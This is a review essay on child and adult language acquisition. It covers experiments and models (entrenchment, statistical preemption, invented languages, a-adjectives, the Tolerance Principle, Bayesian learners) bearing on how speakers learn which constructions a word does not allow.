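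### Watching a child change her mind

From about age three, learners will often extend a verb to a new construction after hearing it only a few times, but are more reluctant with verbs they have heard a great deal. "Defenestrate" and "last" show the same contrast. Toddlers, however, are cautious with verbs they have hardly heard. If Tomasello is right, this is because they have no general pattern to extend, and their caution should disappear as they hear more English, whereas caution based on not having heard a verb in a construction should grow.

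None of these experiments followed a child from her first "She meeked it" to the point where she stopped saying it. The evidence that learners stop using a verb in this way comes from comparing common verbs with rare ones, or older children with younger ones. Bowerman's diaries follow individual children, but they contain no count of what the girls heard. In 2006, Tomasello called the limits on generalisation the "weakest link" in theories like his own. He knew of one experiment on entrenchment and one on preemption, and he had helped to run both. The rating studies have since covered many more verbs and constructions, but almost all the exposure they measure happened before participants reached the laboratory. To see a learner stop using a form, an experimenter would have to control how often the learner hears a new verb, and continue long enough for the missing form to become noticeable.

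## What do invented languages show about learning from absence?

Experimenters can control everything a learner hears if they invent the whole language. They make up a few words and one or two constructions, teach them to volunteers over an hour or several days, and usually pair each sentence with a picture or short film that shows what it means. Because they write every sentence, they can make a verb more common without making its competitors more common, whereas in English the two frequencies nearly always rise and fall together.

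### Two word orders, one meaning

Many later experiments build on *Acquiring and processing verb argument structure*, which Elizabeth Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus published in 2008. Adults spent several days learning an invented language with two constructions for saying who did what to whom. One put the verb first, then the doer, then whoever was acted on. The other swapped the two nouns and added the particle "ka" at the end. Both constructions meant the same thing, and a verb's meaning gave no clue to which it allowed. Some verbs occurred in only one construction and some in both, so learners could discover that a verb was restricted only from its absence in the other construction.

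The learners did discover the restrictions. When they described new scenes, they mostly used a restricted verb in the construction they had heard it in, and they gave lower ratings to combinations they had not heard. Perek and Goldberg (2015) point out in *Generalizing beyond the input* that, on both measures, people kept more closely to a verb's attested construction the more often they had heard the verb. When learners had heard only the verb and the first noun of a sentence, they couldn't yet know who was acting on whom, but their eyes already moved in line with the verb's usual construction.

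Theakston found the same pattern with "spill" and "drip", but here the experimenters decided which verbs would be common, so differences in meaning can't explain it. The result still doesn't separate entrenchment from preemption, because the two constructions were synonymous and every use of a verb in one also competed with its use in the other.

Wonnacott and her colleagues also compared two languages that differed only in whether verbs occurred in both of two constructions. In both languages, one construction was seven times as common as the other. In the "generalist" language, all eight verbs occurred in both constructions. In the "lexicalist" language, seven verbs occurred only in the common construction and one only in the rare construction. Learners then heard each of several new verbs a few times, in a single construction. Those who had learned the generalist language readily used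 such a verb in the other construction too, while those who had learned the lexicalist language used it only in the construction they had heard.

Priming doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had heard each construction equally often. The groups differed in their experience of other verbs. If all eight verbs a learner has heard alternate between the constructions, a few uses of a ninth in only one construction are probably a coincidence. If none of the eight alternates, a single use may be enough to show which construction the ninth takes. A Bayesian model can capture this by learning how much verbs vary in general while it learns about each verb.

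### Do children track the same things?

Wonnacott repeated the comparison with six-year-olds in 2011, using an easier task. The nouns were English, and the children learned which of two meaningless particles went with each. She taught each of four groups a different language and found that the children were sensitive both to which particles each noun appeared with and to the pattern across nouns in general.

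Children may be less sensitive than adults to the wider pattern. In *Skewing the Evidence*, Wonnacott, Brown and Nation (2017) taught similar languages to six-year-olds and adults. Both age groups learned the pairings better, and generalised less, when one particle went with most of the nouns. Adults also generalised more when some nouns took both particles, but the six-year-olds did not. Adults who hear a few words alternate seem to conclude that others may as well.

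Children generalise from several examples more readily than from one. In 2012, Wonnacott, Boyd and colleagues taught five-year-olds a construction that English lacks, in which a verb appears with two nouns and the thing named by the second noun approaches the thing named by the first. The children showed some knowledge of the construction after one day and more after three. They extended it to new verbs more readily if they had heard it with more than one verb, which is an effect of indirect positive evidence.

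### When the other construction would say it better

Speakers of a real language often choose a construction for a reason, and Perek and Goldberg gave learners such a reason in their 2015 experiment. Adults learned six invented verbs and two word orders, one of which they heard only when a pronoun stood for the thing acted on. One group heard each verb in only one order, as in the lexicalist language, while the other heard a minority of verbs in both. Both groups tended to choose the order that suited the noun or pronoun, even with verbs they had never heard in it, and the tendency was stronger in the group that had heard some verbs in both orders.

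Perek and Goldberg (2017), in *Linguistic generalization on the basis of function*, replaced the pronouns with a difference in meaning. One construction described actions with a strong effect, and the other similar actions with a weaker one. Again, learners put verbs into whichever construction fitted the scene, even when they had never heard any verb alternate.

These people had the same kind of evidence as those who learned the lexicalist language in 2008, but they reasonably drew a different conclusion from it. If speakers have used a verb only to describe strong effects, a listener would not expect to have heard it in the construction for weak ones, and its absence there does not mean that speakers avoided that construction in favour of another.

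In their second experiment, Perek and Goldberg changed this for one verb in six. Speakers used it in only one construction, for both strong and weak effects, even where the other construction would have fitted better. Learners became much more reluctant to extend this verb. They also became more reluctant to extend the other trained verbs, apparently because of how this one was used, but they still chose between the constructions by meaning for completely new verbs.

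Thothathiri and Rattinger (2016) offer another explanation in *Acquiring and Producing Sentences*. They argue that learners follow either the individual verb or the general pattern, depending on which better predicts a sentence's structure. This could explain why some invented languages make learners cautious and others don't. Perek and Goldberg doubt that it explains their first experiment, because for participants who had heard no verb alternate, the verb predicted the construction just as reliably as the meaning did.

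### Same words, same counts, different meanings

None of these experiments tested whether people also learn from sentences that don't compete with the missing form. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge tested this in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*. They told 80 English-speaking adults that they would learn to speak like Freddie the frog. Each of Freddie's sentences consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". Two groups heard the same sentences the same number of times but saw different animations with them.

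| Sentence | Times heard | Meaning for the preemption group | Meaning for the entrenchment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| chila gos | 64 | He bounced the ball | He bounced the ball |
| tombat kem | 64 | He made the ball roll | The ball rolled |
| coomo gos | 32 | He dropped the ball | He dropped the ball |
| coomo kem | 32 | He made the ball drop | The ball dropped |

Both groups heard the verb "coomo" with both particles, so they had evidence that a verb can take either one. Neither group heard "chila kem". For the preemption group, it would have meant nearly the same as "chila gos", a competing phrase they had heard 64 times. For the entrenchment group, it would have meant "The ball bounced". They had heard "chila" just as often, but never with that meaning.

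After the training, Freddie's friend Ellie described more animations, and participants rated her sentences from 1 to 5. The main comparison was between unheard combinations such as "chila kem" and the same particles with "panjol" ("spin"), a verb absent from training. Both were new, so a lower rating for "chila kem" would suggest that people had learned something from hearing "chila" in other sentences.

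Samara and her colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it doesn't. They treated anything above 3 as substantial evidence for an effect, anything below a third as substantial evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish the last two cases, since a non-significant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too weak to find it. The Bayes factor was 138.92 for preemption and 0.09 for entrenchment, which means that the ratings were about 11 times more probable if entrenchment had no effect.

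The sizes of the differences are informative too.

| Difference in average rating, in points | Preemption group | Entrenchment group |
|---|---|---|
| Heard combinations minus unheard ones, for restricted verbs | 2.55 | 0.38 |
| Unheard combinations: new verb minus restricted verbs | 0.65 | about −0.35 |

The last figure follows from the others because the groups differed by a full point on that comparison. It suggests that the entrenchment group slightly preferred "chila kem" to "panjol kem", perhaps because "chila" was familiar and "panjol" was not. If so, familiarity could be hiding a small effect of entrenchment. In the top row, familiarity could instead exaggerate the effect, since people had heard "chila gos" dozens of times and may have liked it for that reason alone. The entrenchment group's preference for heard combinations is therefore weak evidence that they had learned a restriction.

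Comparing the two groups avoids both problems. They had heard the same strings equally often, and only the meanings of the particles differed. Familiarity therefore can't explain why one group preferred the combinations it had heard by 2.55 points and the other by 0.38.

The preemption group also seems to have learned something about verbs in general. They rated the new verb almost two points below the heard combinations (a figure obtained by subtraction), although no sentence had competed with it. Two of Freddie's three verbs took a single particle, and people may have expected a fourth to do the same. Most of the 2.55-point gap could therefore reflect caution about any unheard combination, and 0.65 points is the better estimate of how much the competing sentences added for a particular verb.

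### Five studies

The team planned to repeat that experiment exactly, and to run a version with twice as much training, 384 sentences over two days, to see whether either effect would grow. They also wanted to test children. Teaching children how new verbs combine with constructions is difficult, so they switched to nouns that sound like animal noises, such as "squeako" for a mouse and "moo-o" for a cow. For the entrenchment group, one particle meant a single animal and the other meant several. An early version for five- and six-year-olds had extra features that made the test less sensitive, so the team replaced it with a design closer to the adult one. They then planned to test adults on the animal language too.

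*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* reports five studies. In all five, people who had heard a competing form rated the unheard combination lower than the same particle with a new word, as the researchers had predicted. The entrenchment group did not show this effect in any study. Three studies gave positive evidence that there was no effect in that group, and the other two were inconclusive.

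The preemption result is therefore about as secure as any in this field, having been found with verbs and nouns and in adults and children. The evidence against entrenchment is good but depends on how large an effect one expects. For the repetitions, the team assumed that entrenchment would probably produce an effect of at most 0.38 points, which was the entrenchment group's preference for heard combinations. Evidence against an effect of around that size does little to rule out one of 0.05 points, and small effects could build up over years of hearing "laugh".

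The result also conflicts with the study of English verbs in which Ambridge and colleagues found an effect of total frequency but not of competitors. Ben Ambridge worked on both studies. The invented languages provide better evidence about causes because the experimenters controlled the frequencies.

### Did the entrenchment group have anything to learn?

A rational learner who considers what Freddie would have said should conclude almost nothing from the absence of "chila kem". Each time the entrenchment group heard "chila", somebody was bouncing a ball. They never saw a ball bounce on its own while Freddie described it some other way. So he almost certainly wouldn't have said "chila kem" in any of those 64 scenes, even if his language allowed it. The same is true of the children's nouns. A child who has seen one mouse 64 times has no reason to think that mice can't come in groups, or that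 the language has no way to say so when they do.

English would have pushed the adults in the same direction. "Bounce", "roll", "drop" and "spin" all work with and without an object, so an English speaker would expect "The ball bounced" to be possible in Freddie's language too. An experiment with verbs like "laugh" and "giggle" would have been more likely to show entrenchment.

Some versions of entrenchment remain in doubt despite this criticism. If repetition alone makes other uses of a verb sound odd, as Braine and Brooks supposed, the meaning of the repeated sentences shouldn't matter, and 64 repetitions should have had some effect. The results are strong evidence against that idea, at least over a few days, but much weaker evidence against the idea that learners use a verb's total frequency as a rough guide to how often a form could have come up. Outside the laboratory, people who often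 talk about laughing will sometimes talk about making somebody laugh. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), which reanalyses the data from the five studies, also centres on communicative opportunity.

Correction, as well as absence, may have contributed to the preemption effect. In half of the training, adults heard only the verb, guessed the particle, and then heard how Freddie would have finished the sentence. Somebody in the preemption group who guessed "chila kem" immediately heard "chila gos" for the same scene, which is direct negative evidence. The entrenchment group had less use for such corrections, because once they knew what the particles meant, they would guess "chila gos" anyway. The corrections were not entirely reliable, since a person who guessed "coomo kem" might hear "coomo gos" although both were allowed. A version of the experiment in which people only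 listened would show how much the corrections mattered.

### Unlearning mistakes in Spanish

Freddie's pupils had no old habits to unlearn, unlike children who say "Don't giggle me" and adults who are learning a foreign language. English learners often accept "He explained me the lesson", and Robenalt and Goldberg reported in 2016 that non-native speakers take competing expressions into account less than native speakers do. If preemption works through exposure alone, it is surprising that it so often fails for these learners.

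In *Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences*, Tachihara and Goldberg exposed 61 undergraduates who were taking Spanish classes to conventional Spanish sentences over three days. The students became better at recognising that unconventional ways to say the same things were wrong. Tachihara and Goldberg (2025), in *Learning Unacceptability*, conclude that adults can learn in this way without instruction or feedback.

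This is closer to a retreat from error than anything in the invented languages, because the students started out with judgements that needed correcting. It also involves a real language, with all its other words and constructions. But the researchers had less control. They didn't choose what Spanish the students had met before, and people who study a language in class may be more inclined than a four-year-old to treat a model sentence as the right answer. The improvement shows that the non-native speakers can use such evidence to some extent, though they may need more of it or need it in a more concentrated form.

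### From Freddie's language to a first language

Learners of all ages share some of the necessary skills. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, reviews experiments in which infants, young children and adults tracked which sounds occur together and which words appear in similar contexts. But adults and children don't always use these patterns in the same way. In 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Newport taught people a language in which a small grammatical word appeared unpredictably. Adults tended to use it about as often as they had heard it, whereas children were more likely to impose a rule, such as always or never using it. A child who does this with verbs might settle on a restriction sooner than an adult, or might override one in favour of a simpler rule. The noun studies with children reduce the worry that results from adults don't apply to children, but five- and six-year-olds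 have already mastered most of their first language. Nobody has run Samara's comparison with two-year-olds, who can't rate Ellie's sentences.

Another large omission is the link between a verb's meaning and the constructions it takes. Wonnacott deliberately made the pairing of verbs and constructions arbitrary, but English verbs mostly fall into classes with related meanings. In *Semantic Cues Facilitate Structural Generalizations in Artificial Language Learning*, Conwell and Snedeker (2024) gave 24 adults clues of this kind, which helped them to generalise. Experiments without such clues may therefore overstate how much people rely on counting. They still establish that people *can* learn an arbitrary restriction from distribution alone, which some theories had made doubtful.

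The languages are also tiny, and the evidence in them is unnaturally dense. Freddie has three verbs, and the preemption group heard a competitor every time they heard "chila". In the conversations that Wang and colleagues counted, only about one in 18 uses of "laugh" could even have competed with "laughed the baby", and those uses were spread over millions of words. Adults came to disfavor "chila kem" within one session, while Bowerman's daughter C was still using "disappear" with an object at seven. Sparse competitors could explain much of that delay, but a two-day experiment can't show that they do.

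## Could learners rule out forms from positive evidence alone?

Children seldom hear competing forms like "made her laugh" in ordinary speech, so they may rely on more plentiful evidence. Yang argued in 2015 that they do this when they learn to say "the cat is asleep" but not "\*the asleep cat". In his view, they learn the restriction from phrases such as "wide awake" and "right here", and don't need to infer anything from the forms they never hear. He was responding to Boyd and Goldberg, who had used the same adjectives in 2011 as evidence for preemption.

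Linguists call these words a-adjectives. They consist of "a-" and a recognisable stem, as in "asleep" and "afloat", whereas "aloof" has no such stem.

### Six sentences about "ablim"

In Boyd and Goldberg's experiments, adults saw two animals of the same kind on a screen, each with a word printed under it. One animal moved to a star, and the participant said which. If the moving cow was labelled "asleep", the answer could be "The asleep cow moved to the star" or "The cow that's asleep moved to the star". Some labels were invented words, including some that resemble a-adjectives ("ablim", "adax") and some that do not ("chammy", "slooky").

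Participants first watched the experimenter do 12 trials, half with the adjective before the noun and half with a relative clause such as "that's asleep". The three experiments, each with about 20 people, differed only in the words and phrases the experimenter put in the relative clauses. The table shows how often participants then put each type of adjective before the noun.

| What the experimenter put in relative clauses | "asleep" | "sleepy" | "ablim" | "chammy" |
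|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other invented words, unlike "ablim" | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| 2. "ablim" | 14% | 90% | 24% | 94% |
| 3. "ablim and proud of himself" | 31% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

In the first experiment, people had no evidence about "ablim" but already put it before the noun less often than "chammy". They had tentatively extended the restriction to new words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this result as a benchmark for language models.

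In the second, they heard two of the four invented a-adjectives in relative clauses, three times each. Those six sentences cut the rate from 62% to 24%. The rate was 28% for the two words they hadn't heard and 20% for the two they had, which was not a reliable difference, so people applied the evidence to the whole class.

The relative clauses in the third experiment were uninformative. English doesn't allow "\*the proud of himself hamster", so the speaker needed a relative clause whatever kind of word "ablim" was. People apparently recognised this and discounted the evidence. Simple entrenchment can't explain the difference, because they heard "ablim" as often as in the second experiment. This group put adjectives of every type before nouns more often than the first group did, which slightly complicates the comparison. The gap between "chammy" and "ablim" adjusts for this baseline difference,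 and it was 26 points in the first experiment, 70 in the second and 10 in the third.

Small children may be capable of such reasoning. Boyd and Goldberg cite a 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds saw a woman switch on a light with her head. A week later, most of them copied her if her hands had been free, but most used their own hands if hers had been busy holding a blanket.

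However, all the participants in Boyd and Goldberg's experiments already spoke English and avoided "the asleep cow" from the start. The experiments show how adults assign a new word to a restricted class, but not how children discover that the class is restricted.

### "Wide awake" and "right here"

Yang groups these adjectives with words for place, such as "here", and with prepositional phrases, which also sound wrong before a noun ("\*the behind the fence dog"). Both take modifiers such as "right", "straight" and "well", as in "right here" and "right behind the fence". Many a-adjectives do too ("wide awake", "well aware", "fast asleep"), whereas ordinary adjectives don't ("\*The car is right new"). A child who notices this can group "awake" with "here" instead of with "hungry", and she will have no reason to expect "the awake cat". The grouping also has a historical basis, since "asleep"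 was once the prepositional phrase "on sleep".

To see whether children hear enough of this evidence, Yang searched 4.3 million words of speech to American children, roughly as much as some of them hear in a year. He found 12 a-adjectives, eight of which appeared with the relevant kind of modifier. Fifteen other adjectives that start with the same sound, such as "amazing" and "allergic", never did. "Right here" and "right there" occurred more than 3,000 times.

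Preempting sentences were much rarer. In a parsed sample of about 180,000 utterances, Yang found only 65 relative clauses like the one in "Do you have anything that is sharp?", or about one in every 2,800. They contained 46 different adjectives, so a child would hear most adjectives in this position at most once. If she banned every adjective she had heard in a relative clause but never before a noun, she would ban 18, including "careful" and "annoying", and would be wrong about 12 of them. By Yang's count, she would also miss nine of the 12 a-adjectives.

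Yang also explains the experiments differently. He thinks adults recognised "ablim" as an a-adjective from its form, and that hearing it in relative clauses made them surer of this and primed them to use relative clauses. Hearing "ablim and proud" had the opposite effect because people normally join words of the same kind with "and", so "ablim" seemed to be an ordinary adjective like "proud".

Goldberg and Boyd (2015), in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, give a good reply to the priming part of Yang's explanation. People heard equally many relative clauses in all three experiments, but the rate of attributive use dropped sharply only in the second, and it dropped even for words they hadn't heard. The rest of Yang's explanation is harder to dismiss. Both sides think adults have a category of a-adjectives but disagree about how adults acquired it.

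### The Tolerance Principle

Yang found no modifier with "afraid", "alike", "alone" or "ashamed". To extend the restriction to them, a child needs some way to decide when a pattern that holds for most of a class holds for all of it. Yang's answer is the Tolerance Principle, which Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, sets out in full. A rule that could apply to $N$ words is productive, meaning that the learner extends it to new words, only if the number of exceptions $e$ satisfies

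$$e\le\frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

For 100 words, the limit is 100/4.605, or 21.7. The rule survives 21 exceptions but not 22.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. As *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) describes it, children choose whichever arrangement gives them quicker access to a word's form on average. Without a rule, a speaker searches a list of all $N$ words, starting with the most common. With a rule, she must still check the exceptions first, or she would say "goed". Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which makes the probability of the $r$-th most common word $1/(rH_N)$, where $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$. Finding that word in the full list takes $r$ steps, so the average search takes

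$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} r\cdot\frac{1}{rH_N}=\frac{N}{H_N}\approx\frac{N}{\ln N}$$

steps. If she has a rule, each regular word takes about $e$ steps, because she has to rule out every exception. When most words are regular, the rule is therefore faster as long as $e$ is below roughly $N/\ln N$.

Yang applies the same limit to words the learner knows nothing about. The limit for the 12 a-adjectives is 4.8, so a child can extend the pattern to the four she hasn't heard with a modifier. In the 2015 paper, he acknowledges that a simple majority of eight out of 12 would lead to the same conclusion, so these adjectives don't test his formula.

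Suppose a learner knows 100 verbs that might take a construction and has heard 60 of them in it. The other 40 exceed the limit, so she memorises the 60 and uses the construction only with those. She has no rule that would extend it to the other 40, but she hasn't concluded that they are ungrammatical there. This is true whether she has heard each of the 40 three times or 3,000 times in other constructions.

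This differs from indirect negative evidence because the learner never asks whether a particular verb should have appeared in the construction by now. But absence still matters, because the 40 verbs are ones she has not heard in the construction, and if there were only 20 of them, she would have a productive rule.

### How the dative rule could collapse

The double-object dative shows how this learner could first make errors and then stop. In about five million words of speech to children, Yang found 42 verbs in this construction. With 38 of them, the sentence describes causing someone to have something. The other four, such as "call" in "I called him a liar", are within the limit of 11 exceptions, so a child can learn that the construction normally has this meaning.

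The learner then has to decide whether every verb with this meaning can take the construction. The corpus has 49 such verbs, and 11 of them, including "say", "explain" and "deliver", never appear in the construction. The limit for 49 verbs is 12.6 exceptions, so the learner adopts the rule and makes errors like "I said her no". Yang also found "I delivered you a lot of pizzas", from a child aged three years and eight months.

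As a learner acquires rarer verbs, she finds more that cannot be used in the construction. Yang estimated this change using a list of 92 verbs that most adults probably know, ordered by frequency.

| Verbs known | Take the double object | Don't | Limit | Is the rule productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 50 | 34 | 16 | 12.8 | No |
| 92 | 50 | 42 | 20.3 | No |

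This is an elegant solution to half of Baker's paradox, because one formula explains both the errors and the retreat from them, without anyone correcting the child. However, the outcome depends on which verbs are counted. The 49 verbs from the children's corpus support the rule, but the 50 most common verbs on the adult list don't.

Adults still use the construction productively, which is the other half of the paradox. They accepted "I texted them the score" as soon as "text" became a verb. Yang suggests that when a general rule fails, the learner looks for rules within smaller classes, as *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) describes for German plurals. Of the 50 one-syllable verbs on the list, 42 take the construction, so a rule for that class would hold and would cover "text". But it would also cover "say" and again allow "I said her no". The learner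 must therefore find narrower classes, probably based on meaning, and the theory's predictions depend on which ones she tries.

Yang uses "I said her no" against preemption as well. "Say" is one of the most common verbs in English and never takes the double object, yet children make the error. This is a strong objection to entrenchment but a weaker one to preemption, because only sentences like "He said no to her" compete with "He said her no". "He said no" doesn't compete with it, since it mentions no listener.

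### Is "around" an adjective?

Goldberg and Boyd reject the evidence from modifiers. They searched a corpus of 450 million words for adjectives after "right", "well", "far" and "straight". "Well aware" occurred 1,591 times, but almost no other a-adjective appeared regularly with any of the four. Ordinary adjectives did, including 1,300 cases of "far greater". The search left out "wide awake" and "fast asleep", which Yang counts and children hear. But "wide" also modifies "open", which can come before a noun, as in "the open door".

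Goldberg and Boyd also object that "across", "ahead", "apart", "around" and "away" are words for place, not adjectives, which is why they behave like "here". This damages Yang's calculation more than they point out, because all five are among his eight adjectives with modifiers. Without them, only three of the remaining seven adjectives have modifiers, and the number without, four, exceeds the limit of 3.6. By Yang's principle, the child could no longer extend the restriction to "afraid" and "alone".

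A child who grouped "asleep" with words for place might still not learn that "asleep" can't come before a noun, since some of those words can, as in "the outside world" and "the down payment".

Goldberg and Boyd reply that Yang searched for the wrong thing when he found preempting sentences to be rare. They say any sentence with the adjective after a verb can count, provided the speaker would otherwise have put the adjective before a noun. "Be careful" doesn't count, because nobody would say "Be a careful child" instead, so it shouldn't lead a learner to ban "careful" before a noun. They don't count the sentences that do qualify, which are hard to identify automatically, but they agree that such sentences are rare. They think children need far more speech than Yang searched. By age four, children in well-off families have heard about 45 million words, and even those who hear least have heard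 about 13 million.

### Is there a threshold?

The best evidence for Yang's formula comes from infants. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Shi and Emond played 16 sentences to 14-month-olds. The infants learned a word-order rule when 11 sentences followed it and five didn't, but not when the split was ten and six. Yang's formula puts the limit at 5.8 exceptions. The result fits this closely, but a learner who required two-thirds of the sentences to follow the rule would do the same. A larger set could distinguish the two explanations, because with 100 sentences a two-thirds threshold would allow 33 exceptions and Yang's formula would allow 21.

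Results with older learners are mixed. Friedman and colleagues report that in a 2016 experiment by Schuler, Yang and Newport, children aged five to seven either generalised the rule or didn't, depending on how many different words followed it, as the principle predicts. Adults instead used each form in proportion to how often they had heard it. In *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) found that adults' generalisations depended on the number of different words and on how often each occurred. Friedman and colleagues also trained small language models on simple rules with exceptions. The models got gradually worse as exceptions increased, with no sudden drop at Yang's limit, which suggests they learn differently from infants.

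Recordings of one child, Adam, provide another test. He first added "-ed" to an irregular verb at two years and eleven months, when he asked, "What dat feeled like?" By then he had used 300 verbs in the recordings, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is 52.6 exceptions, so strictly he should not yet have had the rule. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of his rarer regular verbs, which is plausible.

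A weakness of the derivation is that it treats exceptions as no more common than other words, although 76 of the 200 most frequent past-tense verbs in speech to children are irregular. If the exceptions were exactly the most common words, a speaker with a rule would find each exception as quickly as in the full list, and every other word at least as quickly, so the rule would never be slower, however many exceptions it had. A child who cared only about speed should therefore adopt "-ed" earlier than the formula predicts.

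Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, criticises the requirement that a learner hear most of a class before generalising. English speakers readily put "pre-" in front of new nouns, as in "pre-tornado". If they know 1,000 nouns that could take it, Yang's principle requires them to have heard roughly 855 of these with "pre-", even though there are no exceptions. They would also have to remember which ones they had heard to keep count, and Goldberg argues that this undermines the idea that rules exist for efficiency.

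Yang's adjective counts illustrate her point. In the 180,000 utterances, 517 adjectives occur after a verb, as in "The cat is nice", and 198 of those also occur before a noun. The remaining 319 far exceed the limit of 83 exceptions. A child relying on this sample could not conclude that adjectives in general go before nouns, so the child would not tend to say "the asleep cat" in the first place. The child might learn the rule earlier from a smaller set of common adjectives, which are more likely to appear in both positions. As with the dative, the prediction depends on which words the child includes. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (2023), Yang replies to another critic that he always meant the principle to work together with the rest of the grammar, not alone.

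### Predictions that differ

The accounts disagree about when children learn the restriction. In 1.9 million words of children's speech, Yang found about 2,300 uses of the 12 a-adjectives and none before a noun. The children were on average just under three, so he concludes that they learn the restriction very early. But "away" and "around" probably make up many of those uses, and a child can repeat "The baby's asleep" as she heard it without knowing that "the asleep baby" is wrong.

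Goldberg and Boyd expect slow learning, and they cite a version of their experiment that Hao ran in 2015 with participants aged six to seventeen. Children under ten did not put "asleep" and "afraid" before nouns significantly less often than "sleepy" and "frightened". Hao's result is better evidence than Yang's because the task gave the children a reason to use the construction. The result fits preemption from sparse evidence, but it doesn't show that preemption was the cause.

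They also differ on the effect of repetition. If a rule is either productive or not, hearing a verb more often in its usual construction shouldn't make its other uses sound worse, but the rating studies repeatedly found that it does. An all-or-nothing rule also doesn't explain why a competing phrase counted against "chila kem" in particular in Freddie the frog's language. However, the errors that Bowerman's daughter C made with "die" and "disappear" favour Yang, because they declined in parallel, as they should if a single rule had stopped being productive.

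A more direct test would be to teach children under ten some new a-adjectives. One group would hear "The pig is right ablim" when nobody needed to say which pig. Another would hear "the pig that's ablim" when there were two pigs to tell apart. Yang's account predicts that the first group will avoid "the ablim pig", and preemption predicts that the second will.

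## Which biases does the inference itself require?

A child can't count "laughed the baby" as missing unless she has thought of it as something people might say. She also has to know that it would mean much the same as "made the baby laugh", have some idea of how often it should turn up, and assume that the sentences she hears are a fair sample of what speakers say. Steven Pinker objected in 1989 that picking out the ungrammatical sentences among all those she hasn't heard is "virtually a restatement of the original learning problem" (quoted in Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010, *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*).

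All four requirements are learning biases in the broad sense. They support the case for innate grammar only if they are specific to language and children couldn't have learned them.

### How often should a form turn up?

Under Berwick's Subset Principle (1985), the learner chooses the smallest grammar that fits what she has heard, so she doesn't need expected rates. But she has to know which possible grammars contain which others, and it is hard to see how she could learn that from speech. Also, under a strict version, if an adult says "Mom laughed the baby" by mistake even once, she adopts a larger grammar that allows it, and nothing she hears afterwards can make her give it up.

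Perfors and colleagues describe a learner who uses other verbs to work out what to expect of a verb. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone draws marbles from several bags and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. One black marble from a new bag is then enough to guess the colour of the rest. For the child, the bags are verbs and the colours are constructions.

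With two constructions, the mathematics is short. Each verb has its own rate of double-object use, and these rates follow a beta distribution across verbs. Let $\beta$ be the average rate, and let $\alpha$ measure how closely individual verbs keep to that average. If the learner has heard a verb $n$ times, $k$ of them in the double-object form, she expects that form next time with probability

$$\frac{k+\alpha\beta}{n+\alpha}.$$

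The learner acts as if she had already heard every verb $\alpha$ times, divided between the two forms in the usual proportion. The table shows what she expects of a verb she has heard only in the prepositional form, if the two forms are equally common overall.

| What other verbs are like | Double object expected after 1 use | After 4 uses | After 20 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all alternate ($\alpha=100$) | 50% | 48% | 42% |
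| They vary widely ($\alpha=1$) | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Nearly all keep to one form ($\alpha=0.1$) | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

She can learn $\alpha$ quickly. Suppose she has heard eight verbs twice each, and each verb took the same form both times. If $\alpha$ is 100, a verb's second use matches its first about 50% of the time, and if $\alpha$ is 0.1, about 95% of the time. Eight matches therefore favour 0.1 over 100 by about 160 to 1. After only 16 sentences, she can infer which form a ninth verb takes from a single use.

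Perfors and colleagues tested their model on the invented languages of Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus. In the language where every verb alternated, adults who heard a new verb only in the rare construction still mostly used it in the common one. A version of the model with fixed expectations about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used the new verb in the common construction 60% of the time. A version with less built in, which also learned those expectations, did so nearly 87.5% of the time, like the adults.

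They then gave the model the dative verbs that adults used in the recordings of Adam. It sorted the verbs into alternating and non-alternating classes without being given the number of classes. It also extended rare verbs to unheard forms more than it did common verbs, and did so less as it received more of the recordings, much as children do. But the sample was tiny, with one use of "explain" and six of "say". The verb with the most evidence against a double-object form was "take", which occurred 16 times, always in the prepositional form. "Take Grandma some flowers" is good English, so a learner who relied on these recordings would be too cautious. The model also predicts only how often a verb takes each form. It never gives a form a probability of zero, so it needs a further step to tell a forbidden form from a rare one.

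Such a model always needs some assumptions at the top level that are there from the start. Perfors and colleagues argue that assumptions at higher levels constrain the learner less, and theirs are very weak. Their model was originally designed to explain how children discover that names for objects usually go with shapes, not how they learn grammar. Expected rates therefore give little support to the claim that grammar is innate.

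### Does it matter where the sentences come from?

A rate is useful only if the sentences are a sample of what speakers would say. A textbook author may leave out a form because it belongs in a later chapter.

Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether adults take into account how the sentences they learn from were sampled. They taught two groups the same sentences of an invented language, with the same information about which were grammatical. One verb occurred 18 times in one word order and never in another. The first group heard the grammatical sentences from an adult speaker of the language and the ungrammatical ones from a child who didn't speak it. The second group guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned the answer.

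The first group overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the missing order, but most of the second group accepted it. The second group used that order in only 20% of their own sentences with the verb, which was not reliably more than the first group. They had apparently noticed how the verb was used but didn't take the missing order to be wrong. Two other experiments, one with more alternating verbs and one with contractions, found the same pattern of judgements.

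Hearing a speaker also made people more cautious in general. In the first experiment, they accepted a verb only about 70% of the time even after hearing it in both orders, compared with 100% in the other group. However, the effect on the missing form was larger than this general caution would explain.

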